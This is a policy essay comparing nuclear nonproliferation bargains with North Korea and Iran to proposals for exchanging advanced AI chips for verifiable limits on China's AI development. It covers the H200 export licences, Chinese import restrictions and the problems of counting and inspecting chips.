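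North Korea's own reactors ran on uranium it mined. Light-water reactors would make it depend on imported enriched fuel. Operators would also have to shut them down to remove fuel, and inspectors would notice a shutdown. Critics objected that the new reactors would also make plutonium, up to about 400 kg a year together. That was far more than North Korea's working reactor could make. However, the country would have no reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium, and the spent fuel could go abroad.

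Neither government trusted the other enough to make its main concession first, so they agreed on a sequence.

| Stage | North Korea's steps | Steps by the United States and its partners | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months | Freeze its facilities under IAEA monitoring | Deliver the first oil and reduce trade barriers | The freeze began in November 1994. The United States eased a few sanctions in January 1995 and many more in June 2000 |
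| While the reactors were being built | Keep the freeze, store the fuel rods safely, stay in the NPT | Supply oil every year and build the non-nuclear parts | The freeze held until December 2002. Oil often arrived late |
| Before key nuclear parts arrived | Satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium work | Prepare to deliver the parts | Never reached |
| As the reactors were completed | Dismantle the old facilities and give up the fuel rods | Deliver both reactors | Never reached |

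This sequence protected both governments from a sudden loss, but it delayed what each wanted most. Inspectors would not learn how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1994 until construction of the new reactors was well advanced, and North Korea would wait at least nine years for electricity from them.

North Korea and the United States both caused delays. North Korea objected to a South Korean reactor design until mid-1995, although South Korea was to pay about 70% of the cost. In September 1996 a North Korean submarine on a spying mission ran aground in South Korea, which held up the project for months. Japan temporarily suspended its support after North Korea launched a missile over Japan in 1998. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of the US Congress weeks after the signing, and Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil. The consortium of the United States, South Korea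 and Japan broke ground in August 1997 but did not pour the first concrete for a reactor building until August 2002.

### Enrichment and the argument over who failed first

By then American intelligence agencies had concluded that North Korea was trying to build a plant to enrich uranium. It had bought centrifuge technology from the network of A. Q. Khan, who had led enrichment in the Pakistani programme that China had helped. In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly confronted officials in Pyongyang and reported that they had admitted to the enrichment programme. North Korea said the officials had only claimed a right to have nuclear weapons.

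The consortium stopped the oil shipments after November. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT. It restarted the reactor and said it had reprocessed the 8,000 rods. In 2006 the consortium cancelled the project, with its reactors about a third complete, and that October North Korea tested a nuclear device.

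The United States maintains that it was keeping its side of the exchange while North Korea secretly looked for another way to make a bomb. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but North Korea had promised to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants on the peninsula. The United States also regarded the 2003 date for the reactors as only a target and held North Korea responsible for some of the delay.

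North Korea says it stopped its reactors immediately and got little in return. The oil came late, most sanctions remained for more than five years, and the new reactors could not be ready by 2003. The United States had also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea. Instead, in January 2002, President George W. Bush called the country part of an "axis of evil".

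On the dates alone, North Korea has a good argument that the United States broke the deal first. The United States was supposed to reduce trade barriers within three months of the signing and did very little for years, while most accounts put North Korea's serious purchases from Khan in the late 1990s. But the two governments could have corrected late oil deliveries, whereas a secret enrichment programme defeated the purpose of the deal, and North Korea could hardly have thought it compatible with the 1992 declaration. It is less certain how far the programme had got in 2002. In 2007 American officials said they had only moderate confidence that North Korea was still working on a production-scale plant. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

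The freeze worked while it lasted. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed for eight years that the reactor was off and that the fuel rods remained in storage. The reactor could otherwise have made roughly 6 kg of plutonium a year. American estimates suggested that the two unfinished reactors could have made about 275 kg a year, enough for dozens of bombs. They deteriorated so badly during the freeze that North Korea never completed them. North Korea received about 3.5 million tonnes of oil but no working reactor.

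The decision to stop the oil shipments in 2002 is therefore hard to defend on practical grounds. It punished North Korea for enrichment that was probably years from producing a bomb, and it gave the country a reason to end the plutonium freeze, which inspectors could still monitor. But continuing the shipments would have rewarded a government caught cheating, and Congress would probably have refused to pay for them. A more limited response, such as pausing work on the reactors while the oil continued, might have kept the inspectors at Yongbyon.

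### The 2015 limits on Iran

Iran once received American nuclear help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (2015) lists pre-revolutionary Iran (before 1979) among the countries whose cooperation agreements with the United States later lapsed. Goodman recounts that the IAEA confirmed in 2003 that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work, and that the agency's Board later found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but Iran kept building centrifuges and had about 19,000 by 2013.

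The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the July 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, let Iran enrich uranium within numerical limits. By June 2025, seven years after the United States left the deal, Iran was far above those limits.

| | Limit in the 2015 deal | Length of limit | June 2025 |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years | Up to 60% |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg as hexafluoride, or about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years | About 9,040 kg of uranium |
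| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, at Natanz | 10 years | Many more, including advanced types |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment | 15 years | Enriching to 60% |
| Plutonium | No reprocessing, and a new core for the Arak reactor | 15 years for reprocessing | No known reprocessing |

American officials chose the limits so that Iran would need about a year to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, compared with two or three months before. A rough calculation supports this. One significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is contained in about 27 kg of 93% uranium. At Holdren's figure of 202 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram, making it takes about 5,430 SWU. The permitted stock of 203 kg at 3.67% would already contain about 940 SWU of that work. If each of the 5,060 centrifuges does 0.9 SWU a year:

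Annual capacity: 5,060 × 0.9 = about 4,550 SWU

Time needed: (5,430 − 940) ÷ 4,550 = about one year

Keeping Iran a year away from having enough material for a bomb would help only if other governments noticed when it started making that material. Iran therefore agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let the IAEA monitor uranium mills for 25 years and the manufacture of key centrifuge parts for 20. This made it harder to supply a secret plant, a risk that inspections in Iraq before 1991 had not covered. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a joint commission could settle the dispute within 24 days. Critics thought this gave Iran time to hide small-scale work, although traces of uranium are difficult to remove.

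Iran's main reward was economic. The United Nations and the European Union lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. The United States stopped penalising foreign companies for many kinds of trade with Iran, but kept most of its ban on trade by American companies. Iranian oil exports roughly doubled.

The deal also had an annex on civil nuclear cooperation, which listed possible projects in reactors, fuel, safety, medicine and research. For most of them, it did not oblige any country to supply anything. Some work began. China and the United States led a group that would redesign the Arak reactor to make much less plutonium, and Russia helped Iran plan to produce isotopes for medicine and industry at Fordow. These projects gave foreign engineers a role at two of the sites that worried other governments most.

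### The American exit

The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. He argued that the limits would expire too soon and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported abroad. He also cited documents that Israel had taken from an Iranian archive, which showed that Iran had kept records of its earlier work on weapons.

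These were serious objections to what the deal covered, but they did not show that Iran had broken the deal's numerical limits. The archive mostly described work before 2004, but it helped the IAEA find uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran never explained the traces to the Agency's satisfaction, so the deal had not resolved doubts about the past.

Iran stayed within the enrichment limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve its trade, without much success. It began exceeding the limits in stages in July 2019, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and began enriching to 60% that April. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy’ Dilemma?*, calls this both a protest and a negotiating tactic. The enrichment also brought Iran much closer to a bomb. The stock permitted in 2015 contained about 7.5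 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg in one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. By June 2025, the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% alone contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

The order of events is clearer for Iran than for North Korea. Iran was within the deal's central limits when the United States left, and it exceeded them afterwards. From January 2016 until mid-2019, the deal kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, but it gave Iran no way to recover the economic benefits it lost when the United States withdrew. The other members had a strong remedy against Iran because any of them could restore UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this.

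### After the strikes of 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared Iran in non-compliance for the first time in nearly 20 years. The same day, Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the attacks, and the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

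In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the process to restore UN sanctions on Iran, just before their right to do so expired in October. They had offered to delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, but the sanctions returned at the end of September.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to Pandey, Oman's foreign minister had said within the previous 48 hours that American and Iranian negotiators had made significant progress. The fighting eased in April, but a long round of talks in Islamabad returned to the old dispute over enrichment. Pandey argues that attacking an NPT member during negotiations set a dangerous precedent, and that Washington may have lost bargaining power if Iran had already moved its enriched uranium.

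Nobody outside Iran can confirm where its enriched uranium is. Bloomberg's *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that IAEA inspectors worked in Iran almost daily before June 2025. In November 2026 they still could not locate the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% or almost 8,600 kg of less enriched material. The Agency told governments that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. The Agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

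The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany again demanded access in November, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and the United States met Iran's demands, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

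The strikes destroyed centrifuges and set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. But while the 2015 deal had reduced both the number of centrifuges and the uncertainty about them, the strikes left other governments knowing much less about the uranium. A small hidden plant would be enough to enrich ten significant quantities of nearly weapons-grade uranium to weapons grade.

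A new exchange looks unlikely soon. Trump suggested on 12 November 2026 that the United States did not need a deal. His nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia may be another obstacle. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, told NPR that Iran would be less willing to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to accept them (*Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

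Inspectors have kept some access at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station, which they visited in September 2026. Russia built it, supplies its fuel and has agreed to take the spent fuel back. Iran has good reason to keep that arrangement going because the plant depends on Russian fuel. However, Iran built its centrifuges itself and can keep inspectors away from them without losing any electricity.

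## Chip agreements proposed on the nuclear model, and chip sales to China today

Inspectors can still visit Bushehr because Iran needs Russian fuel to run it. Proposals for a chip agreement rely on a similar need. A state would open its AI industry to outside checks so that it could keep buying chips better than its own. Two writers worked out such proposals in 2024, and both start with the United States and its allies and put off the question of China. Since December 2025 the United States has allowed sales of a fairly advanced chip to China on much looser terms, but the Chinese government has kept most of those chips out.

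### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, proposed that member states make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, to prevent catastrophes such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon. The members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer countries. Members would also coordinate export controls on chips and cloud computing so that outsiders could not build the riskiest systems.

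The shared benefits make this an exchange by compensating states for the cost of regulation. O'Keefe suggests subsidised use of AI models, reserved computing capacity, help in building local expertise, and cash. He warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave the agreement and keep the chips and trained models it had received. China similarly kept the Westinghouse reactor design when the United States cut back nuclear cooperation. Access to models and rented computers is safer to offer because the supplier can switch it off at once, but a government that fears a cut-off would value it less.

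O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly, and instead proposes an intergovernmental organisation that would write common standards for each member to put into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members such as the United States would use their intelligence agencies to look for lapses. A member that broke the rules could lose access to AI hardware and software.

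That threat works only if the members control the supply. In 2024 the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and TSMC alone made 90% of advanced AI chips. O'Keefe left open whether only democracies could join. He noted that China had shown some interest in preventing an AI catastrophe and was trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, it would lose much less if it were expelled from the agreement.

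### A Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) sets out a similar exchange in more detail. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes national rules for any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times his figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. The company would tell its government before starting, assess the risks, protect the model from theft, report how it uses its data centres, and let independent testers examine the trained model. An International AI Agency would certify countries whose rules met its safeguards. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries without this certificate could not import advanced chips.

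This condition resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule more than the early reactor sales, because it covers the buyer's whole frontier industry as well as the imported goods. If China accepted it, a large training run on Chinese-made chips would, at least on paper, fall under the same national rules as one on Nvidia's, even if no foreign supplier was involved in making the chips.

Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases:

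1. Each state-of-the-art chip gets a unique identifier and an entry in a registry.
2. Owners document the chain of custody, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chips carry governance features in their hardware.
4. The agreement expands to reinforce the Agency's safeguards and monitoring.

The first two phases need little new technology, so they could start long before tamper-resistant meters are ready. To monitor data centres, Belfield describes sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is doing, which should make the check easier for companies to accept. But auditors can test only the chips they know about, so the check would miss a secret data centre full of unregistered Chinese chips.

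The Agency would grow out of a network of AI safety institutes that the United States formed with its partners. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Belfield also proposes a joint AI project led by the United States, with agreements with adversaries in the last of its five phases. Under this plan, the Agency would more likely start without China. China would later have to decide whether to accept rules that others had written, as the non-aligned countries had to with the first guidelines for nuclear exports.

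Aarne and Petrie's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees deal more directly with Chinese-made chips because they include oversight of the factories. China would also have to accept more than under the other two proposals, since foreigners would monitor its production lines as well as its largest training runs.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. This is a strong objection to treating chips as a weapons material, but a weaker one to treating them like reactor fuel, because nearly all reactor fuel also serves civilian purposes and the IAEA counts it without forbidding it. Chips would be harder to inspect than fuel, though, because a chip looks the same whatever job it is doing, whereas inspectors can measure a change in uranium.

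A second objection is that governments may develop the technology themselves. O'Keefe thinks his scheme would work best if private companies did most frontier AI development and governments regulated them in good faith. A government that builds its own systems for national security has much less reason to regulate them strictly. It would probably decide for itself which systems are civilian, as India did with its reactors in its separation plan.

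O'Keefe also warns against copying nuclear inspection as if it were a finished method. Inspectors took decades to develop it, and nobody yet knows whether a determined state could defeat checks on AI chips, or whether those checks would be too expensive or intrude too much on privacy.

Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, which is that they have fewer suppliers. By his count, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Fewer suppliers can agree on terms more easily, and Russia could not have undercut the United States in India if only one country could build reactors. But his count only measures how hard it would be to replace the best chips, and a government may settle for inferior chips of its own.

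Belfield also assumes that better AI will keep requiring much more computing. By 2030, he writes, the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's, in a data centre with tens of millions of chips and a power demand of 5 gigawatts. A data centre that large would be hard for inspectors to miss. He accepts that his case would be much weaker if developers found more efficient methods or spread the work across many sites. An agreement that relied on size alone would then fail to cover an increasing share of dangerous work.

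### American terms for the H200

The US government does not ask for anything like these commitments when it licenses chips for China. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with American export rules, but the US still banned its export to China early in President Trump's second term. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, vetted Chinese companies may now buy the H20 and the more powerful H200, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

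Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales. The Commerce Department's rule followed on 15 January 2026, and it replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with a review of each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Exports may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
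- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- Chinese buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.
- The United States charges a 25% tariff on chips that enter the country on their way to China.

The tariff applies to these sales because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they enter America for testing. It raises money but provides no means of verification. The limit on quantity is relative to American purchases, so China's allowance grows as they do. This limit protects the American lead in computing power but doesn't restrict what China may do with its share.

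| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | H200 licences in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The United States and its allies | The United States and its allies | Nvidia, under an American licence |
| Good supplied | Chips, use of AI models and other help | Advanced chips | A chip two generations behind Nvidia's best |
| Limit accepted | Safety rules for frontier AI | Certified national rules for large training runs | Limits on quantity and on who may buy |
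| Check | National regulators, international experts and other members | An International AI Agency | A test before export, and screening of buyers |
| China's place | Undecided | After the allies | The customer |

None of the listed conditions requires inspection of the chips after delivery or a commitment from the Chinese government. They bind Nvidia and its customers, whereas a 123 agreement binds governments. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft conditions early in the year. Nvidia collected edits from customers including Alibaba and ByteDance, and its top lawyer explained the Chinese companies' position to American officials. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of their changes.

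Recipients also helped to shape nuclear agreements, as India did with great success, so the consultation is not scandalous in itself. Buyer screening is a bigger worry. Reuters found that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American export blacklist. If such a sale can happen under a rule that only restricts who can buy chips, a rule restricting how buyers use them would need far better checks.

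### Why so few chips reached China

The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. But in July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which by August was granting its own import licences case by case. The first H200s went to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

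In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Reuters had reported that ten companies were approved. Even if all ten had received 10,000, the total would be 100,000, a sixth of the number waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

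Ten thousand chips is still a significant number by the standard of the proposals. If the data centre that Belfield expects in 2030 holds 20 million chips equivalent to the H100, his figures give:

Operations per chip: 2 × 10²⁹ ÷ 20 million = 10²²

Chips needed for a run at his threshold: 10²⁶ ÷ 10²² = 10,000

The H200 is at least as fast as the H100, so one of these deliveries could support a training run large enough to need advance notice under Belfield's rules, if the run lasted as long as the 2030 one. He expected governments to raise the threshold over time, so such a run would no longer be at the frontier. Even so, American licences have already covered quantities of chips that he would have tied to inspection.

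Beijing's restrictions are a problem for anyone who hopes to trade chips for limits. China turned away most of a shipment that carried almost no conditions on use, and it would presumably want much more in return for accepting inspectors. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips, and added that Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

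The research firm TrendForce forecasts that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while foreign suppliers' share will fall from 34% to 21% (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026). American bans and Chinese import limits both push buyers towards Chinese chips, so the forecast doesn't prove that those chips are as good as foreign ones. With these market shares, a condition attached to American chips would miss most of the market unless China extended it to its own.

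The companies seem keener on American chips than their government is. They negotiated over the conditions, and China's demand for computing power is growing. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who say that Huawei and Cambricon chips can already handle many tasks in running finished models. The newspaper has every reason to praise domestic industry, but one of the analysts admits that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines. The H200 is therefore a poor test of what China would give for something better. An offer of Nvidia's latest chips, or of the machines to make them, might be worth much more to Beijing, which is also why Washington is much less willing to make it.

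### The American argument over selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in written remarks in December 2026 that a complete ban on chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. He has argued for years that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who wrote in January that sales would boost China's chip industry. Both men have a commercial interest, since Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers.

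Huang is making the claim about dependence that Miller tested on nuclear power. Beijing's caps on purchases suggest that it understands this argument too and intends to avoid Taiwan's position in the 1970s. Huang's prediction about a ban has some support, because China's chip industry has grown under the controls. But Beijing has kept promoting domestic chips since Washington relaxed the ban, so selling the H200 has not stopped that growth either.

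### Rented chips, smuggled chips and retaliation

Chinese companies also get computing power by renting data centres abroad and using smuggled chips. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The forecast was made before the United States issued a rule to restrict the rentals on 16 November 2026.

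The new rule limits sales to overseas data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that Chinese firms valued rented American chips. The rule also removes what might have been the easiest kind of access to put conditions on, because a rented chip stays in a third country, where the host government can let inspectors in and the owner can end the service within a day.

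Researchers reported in 2026 that they had found evidence about chip smuggling in the published weights of leading Chinese models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and patterns in them suggested that developers had trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. This kind of method could help check an agreement after the fact, but only if developers publish their weights, which a government hiding a military system would not do.

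China called the November rule a violation of the trade truce that Trump and Xi had reached in October 2025, and threatened countermeasures. Its mineral exports give it leverage that India, North Korea and Iran lacked in their nuclear deals. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, and much of the world's graphite and antimony. In December 2024 it banned exports of several such minerals to the United States in response to chip controls. It suspended the ban under the truce and extended the suspension on 24 November 2026, a week after threatening to retaliate. The two countries are thus already trading restraint in technology export controls for restraint in mineral export controls, without agreeing to any limits on AI.

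Congress may tighten the controls further. The MATCH Act would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, including older ASML lithography machines. The Senate has added it to the annual defence bill, which improves its chances of passing. Equipment gives Washington its most direct influence over the chips China makes itself, so access to it would be the natural offer in exchange for inspection of Chinese factories, but the Act would only deny supply. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expects China to respond to any new controls by restricting rare earth exports.

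### AI talks without chips

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI safety. According to former Biden administration officials, the Chinese side tied progress to the removal of chip controls. The former officials did not suggest that China offered limits that outsiders could verify. Even so, the Chinese position was closer to the exchange that O'Keefe and Belfield describe than anything the two governments have discussed publicly since.

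The 2026 talks dealt with AI incidents separately from export controls. On 20 September Bessent proposed that each country warn the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel. China's summary of the summit did not mention export controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, found this strange because Xi had regularly raised them with President Joe Biden. Chan thinks Beijing has grown more confident in its own chips. If he is right, the United States has lost some of the bargaining power it had in Geneva.

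Verification has made no visible progress either. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. The promise appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China gave similar unsigned assurances about its nuclear exports in the 1980s.

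EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also points out that the governments have not said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after a warning. Bessent wanted the next round to cover checks on advanced systems before release, which would be a step towards Belfield's national rules, but China's public summary did not mention this. Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Even the first phase of Belfield's agreement would go well beyond that, because a chip registry would show each government how much advanced computing the other has.

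## Whether the exchange would work for AI chips

The argument for selling China AI chips in return for verifiable limits rests on five premises:

1. China wants the offer enough to accept the limits.
2. Other governments can verify the limits without learning more than China can bear to reveal.
3. China can separate its civilian computing from its military computing.
4. Imports for civilian users do not free too much domestic capacity for the military.
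5. The supplier can still punish a breach after it has delivered the chips.

Strengthening one of these premises can weaken another. For example, a better chip makes the offer more attractive, but it also replaces more Chinese chips, which then become available to the army.

### How badly China needs foreign chips

Chinese factories produce very little AI computing power compared with Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or up to 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range of uncertainty.

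Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will make two million chips in 2026 and still arrives at 4%. An Institute for Progress estimate, cited by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei at 1% to 2% of all American production. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, wants to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that it has to compete for capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

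Memory is the main bottleneck in China's production of AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. South Korean companies dominate this market, and American export controls have restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese HBM, while another 750,000 use slower memory and about 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

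Chinese chips are also individually weaker. Huawei's best, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Running finished models on Chinese chips is easier. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips in April 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the resulting demand raised the price of one Huawei chip by about 20%.

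Chinese companies need foreign chips, but their government wants them to manage without them. 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told large AI companies that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had made the American offer harder to accept by saying that letting China buy Nvidia's fourth-best product would keep it dependent on American technology. Senior Chinese officials found this insulting, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

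The offer will probably lose value too. Chinese manufacturers plan to make more than 500,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month by 2030, up from about 30,000 in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that, on optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its output today. That is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but it may be enough for the uses Beijing considers essential.

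The first premise, that China wants the chips enough to accept inspections, is false for the H200, since Beijing has kept most of those chips out even without inspections. Nobody has tested the premise with a better chip. Nvidia at one point asked to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips, but President Trump never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

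### What inspectors could count

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and they know roughly how much makes a bomb. An agreement on AI needs a quantity that inspectors can check in a similar way.

| What to count | How inspectors would check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Compare serial numbers with a registry | What the chips are doing, and chips that nobody registered |
| Data centres | Visit declared sites and study satellite images | Hidden sites, and small sites that work together |
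| Electric power | Read meters and look for heat | Whether the power serves AI or other computing |
| Training runs | Compare logs with the work the chips could have done | A run hidden in the unexplained remainder |

Chips are the best starting point for safeguards. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer them to data centres because developers are learning to train one model across many sites, secret sites may be hard to find, and few companies supply the chips. Inspectors could begin immediately by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to check that none leave. The count should match the records exactly, as it should for fuel assemblies in a storage pond.

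A count of chips also needs a common unit. Chris McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that what matters is the number of chips multiplied by their quality. Counting in H100-equivalents would do this for arithmetic, but some work depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output in 2028 will be about 1% of Nvidia's in arithmetic and 3.2% in memory speed. Negotiators could therefore triple China's official share by choosing memory speed as the measure instead of arithmetic.

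The IAEA's physical inventory listing is an itemised report of the nuclear material at a site. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests a confidential equivalent for the chips, servers and networking equipment in a data centre. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no agency has the power to demand such reports, which is a political obstacle rather than a technical one.

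The opening inventory would be harder. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will have made 2.3 million AI chips in 2025 and 2026. If its records of where they went were wrong by 5%, inspectors would not know about 115,000 of them. Even at half the speed of an H100, 20,000 Huawei chips could complete a training run at Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months.

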